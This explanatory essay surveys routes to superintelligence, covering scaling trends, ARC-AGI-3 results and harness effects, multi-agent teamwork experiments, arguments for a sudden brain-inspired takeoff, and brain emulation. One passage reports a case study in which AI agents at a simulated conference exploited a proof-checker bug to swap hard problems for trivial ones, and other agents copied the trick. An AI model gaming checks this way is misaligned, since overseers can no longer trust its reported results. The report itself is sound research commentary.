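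Growth of tenfold a year would multiply effective compute by 1,000 in three years and by 10 billion in ten. The researchers warn that each of the three rates is uncertain and that the errors multiply too. Their figure is at the low end of published estimates, and one recent study put the gain from algorithms alone at about sixfold a year. But spending cannot keep growing at the recent rate for long. If it rose 2.5-fold a year for another decade, it would be more than 9,000 times higher than today, which no economy could afford.

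Developers may also run short of good human-written text, perhaps later this decade. They can generate more with AI, but a model trained carelessly on its own output tends to get worse. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, avoided this by searching for better moves than its network first suggested, then training the network to suggest those moves straight away. This works in board games because the rules determine who won. It can also work in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check many answers, but it is harder to apply to questions whose answers can't be checked reliably.

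### What happened to the ARC-AGI tests

Scaling laws predict a model's error, but a lower error doesn't directly show whether the model can handle an unfamiliar problem. The ARC-AGI puzzles were meant to test this. Each has its own rule, so memorised facts are of little use. HRM and the Tiny Recursive Model had stayed below 10% on ARC-AGI-2. But in July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, a far larger general-purpose model, scored 90.4% on it and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

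By then ARC Prize had released a harder test. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple games that come without instructions, so the player has to find out what each action does and what the goal is. The score for each level depends on how many actions the player takes:

score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

On ARC-AGI-3, an AI that takes 100 actions where the human standard is 10 gets 1%, even if it completes the level. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people had solved all 135 games, but the best model at the launch in March 2026 scored 0.37%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%, about 18 times the score of the company's previous model three months earlier. Alberto's commentary on that result, *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, extends the trend and predicts that AI will master the test by the end of the year.

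| Model | ARC-AGI-3 score under ARC Prize's standard conditions |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (best at launch, March 2026) | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% |

The scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that presents the game to the model and controls what it can remember. OpenAI noticed that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record became long, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each turn. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. Sol also produced about a sixth as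 much output. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48% by the same measure.

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, considers such settings fair if they are general-purpose and available to every customer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the test. In an experiment with Duke University that illustrates the problem, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a harness hand-built for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

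ARC Prize now publishes results for both kinds of fair harness. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own memory features. Many news reports compared this with Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explained that the two scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still an eightfold rise. Better memory helped Astra more than extra thinking did. With its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the harness with OpenAI's memory features, well above its best result in the standard harness.

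Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI in this way even after AI could finish the games.

### What the sceptics argue

Yann LeCun, Gary Marcus and Sutton himself doubt that language models will lead to human-level intelligence, but for different reasons. LeCun thinks learning to predict text teaches a machine too little about the physical world, so he proposes a different architecture. ARC-AGI-3 hardly tests this objection, because its games take place on a flat grid and follow fixed rules.

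Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that neural networks generalise poorly beyond the kinds of examples in their training, and that engineers should combine them with explicit symbols and rules. Astra's results count against the first claim. The second is harder to judge, because while playing, Astra wrote itself a compact shorthand for where objects were, how they interacted and which actions to take in what order. Marcus could reasonably say that this confirms the value of symbols, but Astra devised the notation itself, whereas people had to write most of the rules in a system like Soar.

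The newest models may also have improved partly because they had practised on similar games. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5's gains were much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 did well on a puzzle with common mechanics, but scored below the older Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. These results don't prove that Anthropic trained on such games, and they aren't direct evidence about Astra, but they are a reason to test models on formats their developers have never seen.

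People often cite Sutton's essay in support of language models, although he ends it by asking for "AI agents that can discover like we can". Text written by people mostly contains what they have already discovered. Sutton and the AI researcher David Silver have since argued that AI should learn mainly from its own experience of acting in the world.

Today's models can't build lasting skills after training, because developers freeze their parameters when it ends. Anything a model learns later has to fit into its notes or its record of the conversation. Astra can work out an unfamiliar game this way, but finishing it doesn't make Astra a better player in general, whereas a person who played a hundred such games would improve. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that current methods will not reach AGI without additions such as continual learning, the ability to keep learning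 after training. They think developers may be able to add this ability to existing networks, in which case the sceptics would be right about today's models but wrong that the whole approach is a dead end.

Alexander Lerchner, one of their co-authors, raises a deeper objection. He suspects that models trained on human ideas can recombine those ideas but can't form fundamentally new ones. If a modern network were trained on as much text as today, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton, it seems very unlikely that the network would arrive at general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation and calculus. Nobody can run this experiment properly, since far too little writing survives from that period.

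Recent results in mathematics show that AI can at least prove things that people have not. One example is OpenAI's proof that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can become infinite in a finite time. But neither a proof that uses existing concepts nor success at games designed to require no specialist knowledge settles Lerchner's question.

The record also can't show how much of the improvement came from scale. Developers now put at least as much computation into later training, including practice on artificial tasks, as into the original learning from text. ARC Prize calls Astra a major advance but does not claim that it is AGI, because the games are closed and predictable in ways that the real world is not.

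### Could many human-level systems add up to a superintelligence?

If networks reached human level and then stopped improving, the cost of running them would probably keep falling. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms would cut the cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year, even if spending on hardware stopped growing. At fourfold a year, a job that takes $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running far faster than a person, would amount to superintelligence.

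Numbers alone would not be enough for superintelligence. Under Genewein and colleagues' definition, a superintelligence must outperform teams of experts. Tens of thousands of human-level AIs, working at human speed and organised as people are, would at best match those teams.

Copying AI systems could allow a finer division of labour. An organisation could train one copy as a specialist, duplicate it as often as needed and shut the duplicates down afterwards. Copies could also share memory. People have to compress what they know into speech or writing, but an AI can pass on its complete records, and identical networks can pool the changes that learning makes to their parameters. Pooling skills as well as records would require continual learning, which today's models lack. An AI chief executive could talk to every employee at once, which would reduce the need for layers of managers.

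Identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 101 advisers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote will be right about 98% of the time, but if they are copies that all make the same errors, it will be right only 60% of the time. Human groups benefit from members with different knowledge, and Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question whether copies with different instructions can benefit in the same way.

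Communication can spread bad ideas as easily as good ones. In a 2026 case study, a group of agents had to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no way to stop the cheats.

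Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured the costs and benefits of teamwork in a controlled experiment. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- independent agents, whose answers a program joined together without checking them;
- agents under an orchestrator, which divided up the work and reviewed the results;
- agents that all debated with one another;
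- a hybrid with an orchestrator and some direct discussion.

The researchers ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. One model was no longer available for two of the sets, which left 260 combinations. The single agent and the teams had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget, so each team member had fewer turns than an agent working alone.

| Task | Change in average score compared with a single agent |
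|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Work in a computer's command line | −19% to +2% |
| Software repair | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

Teams of agents did better at financial analysis because they could study regulatory filings, news and other material in parallel. With an orchestrator, the average success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depended on the one before. A single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting it. Teams assigned separate agents to the recipe and the inventory, although neither job needed its own agent. They used much of their budget on messages.

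Teams generally did worse at tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. Checking helped to contain errors. By a measure based on the agents' logs, independent teams amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for teams with an orchestrator. The practical effect was smaller, as teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. The smaller differences in the table may also be unreliable, because the software and command-line tests used only 20 tasks for each combination.

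Kim and colleagues show that dividing a fixed budget among agents often wastes it. The case for collective superintelligence depends on adding far more computation, which their experiment deliberately ruled out. Even so, extra agents can't speed up steps that have to happen in order. If such steps make up a tenth of a project, adding agents that work at the same speed could get it done at most ten times sooner.

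A more recent paper, *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), reaches the similarly cautious conclusion that anyone who proposes a team of agents to serve users should have to show that it beats a single agent.

### How far ahead can anyone see?

Unlike the other AI routes, scaling has a long record, which lets analysts extrapolate spending and chip performance a few years ahead. Scaling laws also give a reasonable estimate of how well a network of a certain size will predict text, though they sometimes fail outside the range in which researchers fitted them. Predicting when a model will be able to do a particular job is much harder.

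One reason is that small errors accumulate over a long task. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result, it completes k steps with probability p^k. *Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) applies this formula to an agent that buys supplies for a company. With six steps and a 90% chance of success at each, the agent completes 53% of its purchases. Ding and Wang work for the online marketplace company Alibaba and use the calculation to argue for commercial systems that respond to agents more predictably.

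The same formula shows how steady progress can produce a sudden new ability. On a 50-step task, a model that is 90% reliable at each step succeeds about once in 200 attempts. At 99% reliability, it succeeds 61% of the time. Gradual improvement at each step can therefore look like a sudden leap if only finished tasks are counted. Real agents can notice some mistakes and try again, so the formula overstates how often they fail. But it helps to explain why researchers disagree about whether large models acquire abilities abruptly or only appear to because of how tests are scored.

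Forecasters can partly solve the problem by putting many tests on a common scale, so that the trend continues when models master any one of them. This measures general progress better, but it doesn't identify which ability will come next. There is even less data on teams of agents. Kim and colleagues built a statistical model from their experiment. It picked the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations they had held back to test it, but explained only about 37% of the variation in scores. The model is more useful for choosing how to organise a few agents than for estimating what a million of them could do.

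## Would a brain-inspired breakthrough arrive suddenly?

If researchers worked out how the brain learns, superintelligence might follow within weeks, or only after decades of further engineering. Steven Byrnes, who divides the brain into a learning and a steering subsystem, argues in detail for the shorter gap. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) defends an old scenario in which a small team with little computing power builds a superintelligence that hardly anyone foresaw. He estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance instead expect a continuous path from today's language models.

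His argument has three main premises:

1. A compact learning algorithm underlies human intelligence, and language models lack it.
2. Training and running a human-level mind with this algorithm takes only modest hardware.
3. The algorithm does nothing impressive until it is nearly complete.

Byrnes concludes that the step from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most about two calendar years. A single training run might cover the whole step. He expects recalcitrance, in Bostrom's formula, to be low, so takeoff would be sudden even if AI did nothing to improve itself. By his account, the scenario AI 2027, which predicts that language models will reach superintelligence, assumes millions of person-years of research for the same step.

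The argument also assumes that language models don't reach superintelligence first. Byrnes states this as a belief without arguing for it. He thinks language models get their power almost entirely from imitating human writing, so existing human knowledge limits how capable they can become. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is evidence against a limit that low.

### How compact is the algorithm?

Byrnes's main evidence is the brain. The instructions for building it must fit into the genome, and little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Yet this one design, unmodified, let people invent farming, science and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah. He also points to the uniformity of the cortex.

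Byrnes argues that a breakthrough could be very valuable and still not have been found, though he concedes that sudden breakthroughs with huge profits are rare. His examples are wheeled suitcases, which people could have made long before they did, and the Riemann hypothesis, which remains unproven despite a $1 million prize. Mathematical proofs often look simple only after someone has found them.

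A simple core could still need much more work. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Byrnes that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet today's models took years of research. Another critic suggested that the brain might depend on 20 separate innovations, each hard to discover. Researchers who had found only a few might have a mind that was very expensive to run, or about as capable as an unskilled worker, and would still have to look for the rest.

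Other critics doubt that understanding the cortex would lead to a major advance. In the LessWrong discussion of *Foom and Doom 1*, one commenter said that several newer network designs, such as Mamba and RWKV, match the transformer without substantially beating it. This suggested to him that most gains come from scale, although the designs may share a limitation. Another commenter, who had built models of the basal ganglia, thought the cortex does roughly what a transformer does. On this view, language models lack a counterpart to the structures beneath the cortex. The breakthrough would then be an addition to a language model, and the companies with the best language models would be well placed to make it.

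### How many brains fit in a data centre?

The hardware a brain-like mind needs depends partly on how much computation the brain performs. In a 2020 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated this from the brain's synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to one another. A brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 of them, and each passes on a signal between 0.1 and 1 times a second on average. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 arithmetic operations to reproduce the effect of each signal. Multiplying the low figures together, and then the high ones, gives the range:

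10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 operations a second

10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 operations a second

His central figure was 10^15, which he thought more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software.

Byrnes guesses that one gaming processor would be enough, even for training. He expects training to take about a thousandth of the computation that went into language models in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, and a thousandth of that is about 2 × 10^22. Ten data-centre chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would finish that in 23 days.

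If Byrnes is anywhere near right, there is already a large hardware overhang, a stock of computers big enough to run many copies of a new kind of mind on the day it is invented. Take a cluster of 200,000 such chips, which can perform 2 × 10^20 operations a second in total. Dividing this by the estimates for one brain gives:

| Operations a second for one brain | Brain-equivalents in the cluster |
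|---|---|
| 10^13 | 20 million |
| 10^15 | 200,000 |
| 10^17 | 2,000 |

Even 2,000 tireless researchers would be enough to staff a large institute. But the division counts only arithmetic operations, so for any given estimate of the brain's computation, it gives an upper bound on the number of researchers.

Memory limits could drastically reduce the number of minds the cluster could run. If each of 10^14 synapses took up one byte, a mind would need 100 terabytes. Nvidia's H100, a chip with about the speed assumed here, holds 80 gigabytes, so one mind would fill 1,250 chips and the cluster would hold only 160 minds. Identical copies could share most of this storage, but each copy that learned from its own experience would need to store its own changes. A better design might also store the same knowledge in far less space.

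Moving data takes time as well. An H100 can perform about 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its main memory. If a mind used each stored connection for only a couple of operations before needing the next, the chip would be idle more than 99% of the time. Engineers had a similar problem with the original transformer. Byrnes (2026) explains in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that its memory demands left chips doing almost no useful work on long texts until researchers found versions of attention that needed less memory.

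The cluster also has to train the mind before it can run copies. Thirty years of a brain's activity at 10^15 operations a second comes to about 10^24 operations, which the cluster could in theory perform in under an hour and a half. However, Greenblatt expects early versions of a new algorithm to be about 1,000 times less efficient than the brain. Training would then occupy the whole cluster for about two months, or for 16 years if the brain performs 10^17 operations a second.

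The history of language models gives another reason to doubt that a basement computer would be enough. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, many past improvements helped more as computation grew. If a brain-like algorithm behaved the same way, its advantage might not show on a gaming processor. Byrnes considers today's scaling curves irrelevant to such a different algorithm. He may be right, but then the curves can't support his low estimate of the computation needed either. That estimate rests on his own view of what the brain computes.

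### Would a half-finished version be useful?

Byrnes compares a brain-like AI to AlphaZero, which learned to play games from scratch. Language models become useful early because they imitate people, whereas a brain-like AI would have to work its way up to human understanding. Byrnes can't think of an obstacle that would stop it from reaching superintelligence once it could do intellectual work that language models can't. Its developers could then give it more neurons, run it faster and copy it.

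He doubts they would release it before then. Because training would be so cheap, they would have little need for revenue to buy more chips, and their engineers would gain more by improving the model than by turning it into a product. Superintelligence could then arrive while its developers were still testing.

Greenblatt expects weaker versions of a brain-inspired approach to be useful much earlier, especially in combination with language models. Companies would invest in them and run them on huge clusters to make up for their inefficiency. He predicts that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming processor, someone will use a cluster with much more computing power to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. Progress might still speed up sharply, but the approach would no longer be obscure by then.

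He also interprets AlphaZero's record differently. He estimates that going from a skilled human level of play to a strongly superhuman one takes about 30 to 300 times as much computation. For AI that matches top human experts in general, he expects slower gains, about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability for every tenfold increase in computation. At that rate, a gain as large as the one he describes in Go, about 5.5 standard deviations, would take nearly 40,000 times as much computation. A team that started with ten chips could rent 3,000 for the 300-fold increase, but it would need almost 400,000 for the 40,000-fold increase unless it trained for longer or improved the algorithm.

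Evolution seems to support Greenblatt. It built the brain in small steps and kept those that helped, so parts of the design must have been useful without the rest. But engineers may not rediscover the parts in the order they evolved. Someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place, even though earlier, cruder engines worked. A commenter in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* made a similar point about brain emulation, comparing it to stealing a technology from behind a lock, where better lock-picking tools yield nothing until the lock opens.

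In his reply to Greenblatt, Byrnes narrows the claim, saying only that it would take little work to get from an AI that does impressive things language models can't do to a superintelligence. As language models improve, a brain-like AI has to do more to meet that standard. It could get steadily better for ten years and still count as irrelevant because language models were ahead of it. The public might then be surprised, but specialists who followed the new approach would have had ten years of evidence.

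Investors and the public also pay attention to approaches that are far from finished. AMI Labs raised more than $1 billion without announcing a product, and millions of people saw posts about the Hierarchical Reasoning Model when all it could do was solve puzzles. Byrnes could answer that neither has the right algorithm, and that having many promising candidates makes the right one harder to identify. Still, these examples are some evidence that a promising partial version would attract funding.

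### How often has technology jumped ahead of its trend?

The research group AI Impacts looked for abrupt progress in the history of technology, to help judge whether AI might advance abruptly too. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a technology stands at 600 units and has been gaining two a year. If it reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is 95 years.

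AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, covers 38 trends. Ten events clearly put a technology more than a century ahead of its previous trend, and 32% of the trends contained at least one such jump. That share is an upper bound on how common such jumps are, because the researchers picked trends they suspected contained jumps. A separate count, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, suggests that perhaps 4 out of 50 technologies would show a jump as large and clear, and that even this may be too high.

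AI itself provided no examples of sudden jumps. Chess programs never made more than ten years' worth of progress at once between 1984 and 2018. Neither did image recognition when AlexNet appeared in 2012, although the data from before AlexNet covered only two years.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, examined what lay behind the ten large jumps. Four of them are particularly relevant to AI:

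| Event | What it improved | Size of jump | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 years | A new source of energy, which needs a critical mass to work |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 years | A missile needs enormous speed to travel that far |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 years | Planes had become fast before they had the range |
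| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 years | A new class of material |

Transatlantic flight is a good model for Byrnes's scenario. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 was already about as fast as the ocean liners of the time. Planes got much faster over the next 16 years, but none could cross the Atlantic without stopping, so ships still held the record. When a plane had the range to cross, it was about four times as fast as the ships. A brain-like algorithm could improve in the same way while language models held all the records.

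Grace points out that people could have predicted the missile's jump by watching rockets get faster. They might also predict a similar jump by a brain-like algorithm if they measured its progress, for example by tracking how much experience it needs to learn a new skill. People who watched only the top of the leaderboard would not notice the algorithm until it overtook the language models.

Breakthroughs can also change the pace of later progress. After the discovery of YBa2Cu3O7, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.41 before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Such an acceleration gives people more time to react than a single leap would.

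### Was the transformer a jump?

The transformer is the most important recent algorithmic change in AI, but researchers disagree about how much of the later progress it explains. Genewein and colleagues attribute gains in algorithmic efficiency largely to many small improvements rather than to a few breakthroughs like the transformer. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that small improvements fall far short of explaining these gains.

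They started from an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small experiments, they tested important innovations from those years, which together accounted for less than a tenfold gain. They estimated that other innovations contributed less than another tenfold gain. The combined gain was therefore less than 100-fold, which left a factor of more than 220 unexplained.

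*Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* attributes most of the decade's gains to innovations that help more at larger scale. Byrnes (2026) names two: the switch from older recurrent networks to the transformer, and the better balance of model size and data that Chinchilla introduced. Suppose the transformer is 5 times as efficient as its predecessor in a small training run and 50 times as efficient in a large one. A company that adopted it in 2018, then moved from the small run to the large one just by buying more chips, would appear to have made its algorithms ten times better since then, even though it hadn't changed them.

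Byrnes thinks all other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 amount to less than a tenfold gain. He takes this as modest support for a sudden takeoff, because it suggests that researchers who find the right approach soon get most of its benefit. He admits that he has never trained a language model and that the comparison is weak evidence. His figure excludes better training data and methods for handling long texts, both of which he considers important.

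The transformer's effects arrived gradually. Google researchers published it in 2017, but GPT-4 came out only in 2023, after companies had spent years building bigger computers and learning to use them. A hardware overhang could remove much of that delay. If the next algorithm also works best at large scale, clusters big enough to show its full advantage will already exist. Takeoff could then be sudden even if Byrnes is wrong about modest hardware. But it would probably begin at a company with a large data centre, so a government could at least know where to look.

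### Why nobody can forecast the discovery

Genewein and colleagues distinguish improvements to the current approach from paradigm shifts, which would mean a completely new architecture or training method. Many researchers are working on improvements such as continual learning and longer memory and testing them on the most advanced models, so outsiders can follow much of the progress. Genewein and colleagues think a paradigm shift is most likely when such improvements stop working, but nobody knows when that will be.

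They also call the effects of such a shift nearly impossible to predict. Nobody can measure how close researchers are to an idea they haven't had. Even after the discovery, the new approach's requirements for data, memory and chips could differ so much from today's that existing forecasts would no longer apply. Byrnes estimates "probably 5 to 25 years" until the next paradigm but adds that nobody knows.

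The number of people who will be able to look for a brain-like algorithm is easier to forecast. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion estimated that a training run with roughly as much computation as a human lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 in 2030. At that price, many university groups could afford to test an idea for such an algorithm, but nobody knows how many ideas they would have to test.

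## Could a human brain be copied into software and then improved?

Whole brain emulation would let engineers copy a working brain neuron by neuron and skip the search for its learning algorithm.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as a brain, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes. The report gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either find the memory or report that there was none.

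### Recording, mapping and modelling

Researchers start by recording a living brain. They can alter an animal's genes so that its neurons glow when active, then film the glow through a microscope. This method records many neurons at once but is usually too slow to show single spikes. Electrodes can record single spikes, but from at most a few thousand neurons. Nobody has yet recorded single spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

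The next step, mapping the wiring, destroys the brain. Researchers preserve it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and human proofreaders correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue up to twentyfold in a gel so that ordinary light microscopes can image it. It also lets researchers stain particular proteins, which electron microscopes mostly can't show.

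Finally, researchers write an equation for each neuron, connect the equations according to the map, and adjust them until the model reproduces the recordings. They test the model on recordings they held back, or connect it to a simulated body and watch how it behaves.

| Animal | Neurons | Best recording | Wiring map | Models so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | About half the neurons | About ten complete maps | Crawls towards a chemical in a simulated body |
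| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | About 80% of the brain, roughly once a second | Whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished | Single circuits, such as one that controls the eyes |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Tens of thousands of neurons | Complete | Whole brain, tested on feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 1 million neurons | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | Parts of the visual cortex |
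| Human | 86 billion | Tiny samples from patients | One cubic millimetre, mostly not proofread | All neurons, with guessed wiring |

The human model in the table is only a rough approximation of a brain. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) explains that a team at Fudan University extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one team member's brain, a scan far too coarse to show single cells. The model ran on 14,000 processors at 1/120th of natural speed, so five minutes of brain activity took ten hours.

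Mapping large brains has much better prospects than recording their activity. Microscopes can work through dead tissue gradually, but a living brain has to be recorded all at once, and light doesn't reach most of it. Schons calculates that recording a whole mouse brain would take 14 billion measurements a second. The best optical recordings make about 20 million, measuring a million cells about 20 times a second.

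Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose to learn from small animals how a neuron's connections and molecules determine its behaviour, then apply those rules to maps of larger brains. Some early evidence supports this, but only from a single circuit. A simple model of about 3,000 zebrafish neurons, with wiring taken from one fish, correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons in 20 other fish responded to eye position. For a harder test, researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in one fish and then scanned the same fish's brain. They expected to finish its connectome in 2026.

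### Why nobody has emulated the worm

Critics of brain emulation often point out that no one has faithfully emulated the worm *C. elegans*, even though it has only about 300 neurons and researchers published its wiring in 1986. The most advanced attempt, BAAIWorm (2024), models 136 of the neurons in detail and reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl, but little else.

Part of the explanation is that a crawling worm bends and twists so much that software loses track of its neurons. The best recordings of freely moving worms capture less than a third of their neurons. The wiring map also leaves out some signals. When researchers activated the worm's neurons with light and measured the responses across 23,433 pairs, the signals often took routes that the map didn't predict. Neurons also influence one another by releasing molecules outside their synapses, which a wiring diagram doesn't show.

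Recordings alone don't make up for the missing information. Zanichelli and colleagues describe neural networks that were trained on recordings from 284 worms and could predict a worm's brain activity about 14 seconds ahead. Predicting about two minutes ahead would require recordings from some 8,400 worms. A model that also used the wiring might need fewer, but nobody knows how many.

### A fly brain built from its wiring

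The fruit fly gives emulation its best result so far. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the whole adult fly brain based on FlyWire, a connectome that took 33 person-years to proofread. The neuroscientist Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains how little else went into it. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, leaks some of the total away over time, and fires when it passes a threshold. Every neuron has the same threshold, delay and other settings. When neuron j fires, its effect on neuron i is:

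effect = c × A_ij

A_ij is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, with a minus sign if j inhibits its targets. The constant c is the same for the entire brain, and the researchers set it by trial and error. Suppose one neuron makes 20 excitatory synapses onto a target and another makes 5 inhibitory ones. If both fire together, the target receives a net input of 20c − 5c = 15c.

The researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons and let the activity spread. The resulting pattern matched recordings from feeding flies reasonably well, and the model also predicted activity in the grooming circuit. The researchers fitted only one number for the whole brain, so these results are strong evidence that the wiring itself determines much of what these circuits do.

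But feeding and grooming are simple, largely innate behaviours. According to Schons, most of the virtual brain was silent during the feeding test, and the model didn't fly, court or learn. It omits the strengths of individual synapses, the electrical differences between neurons, the effects of hormones, and plasticity, the changes in connections that allow a brain to learn. Mineault adds that wiring is very similar from fly to fly, whereas learning shapes much more of what the mammalian cortex does. Success with flies is therefore weaker evidence about human brains than the neuron counts might suggest.

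In March 2026 a startup, Eon Systems, announced that it had connected a simulated fly brain to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the brain was based on Shiu's published model, and that Eon had not released the new link to the body. The FlyWire scan didn't include the nerve cord, so Eon couldn't trace the real motor neurons. Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario* reports that Eon instead matched brain signals to ready-made movement patterns. The article also repeats Eon's claim of 91% accuracy in reproducing behaviour, a figure that depends heavily on which behaviours Eon counted. Shiu owns shares in Eon, as he discloses in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a revised summary of the report he co-wrote with Zanichelli and colleagues.

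A newer map includes the nerve cord that the earlier one lacked. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes this map of a male fly's complete central nervous system, the largest brain map to date. It contains 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. Within days of its publication in September, people were posting videos of virtual flies playing video games. Mineault examined the projects whose code he could find and concluded that most did not show a working loop from the senses through the brain to the muscles. In some, a separate trained program was mainly responsible for the gameplay. The fly that played Beat Saber, a rhythm game, had practised on one track and couldn't play others.

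### The price of a human connectome

According to Schons, the Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading. A human brain has about 1,230 times as many neurons, so the middle column of this table multiplies the mouse costs by 1,230. The last column shows the effect of PATHFINDER, a Google program released in 2025 that Schons says reduces human proofreading about 80-fold.

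| Cost | Mouse, 2023 methods | Human, 2023 methods | Human, 80 times less proofreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200–300 million | $250–370 billion | $250–370 billion |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | $8.6–26 trillion | $110–320 billion |
| Total | $7.2–21 billion | $8.8–26 trillion | $350–690 billion |

Automating proofreading lowers the price of mapping a human brain from an impossible sum to one that a few rich governments could pay. PATHFINDER learns what real neurons look like from thousands of examples that people have checked, and rejects proposed joins that look biologically implausible. It doesn't make microscopes cheaper, so imaging becomes at least as expensive as proofreading.

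Scaling by neuron count probably underestimates the cost for a human brain, because imaging costs depend on volume. A human brain has roughly 2,800 times the volume of a mouse brain, so imaging alone could cost $560–840 billion with the 2023 methods. Wellcome's range for proofreading works out at $100–300 per mouse neuron, but Schons puts the current cost for rodents at about $1,000 per neuron.

Expansion microscopy could make imaging cheaper, since light microscopes cost less than electron microscopes. The non-profit laboratory E11 Bio is giving each neuron its own combination of coloured protein labels, which would make neurons easier to tell apart. Schons expects the first human connectome to cost about $100 billion, and later ones tens of billions, if proofreading becomes almost fully automatic.

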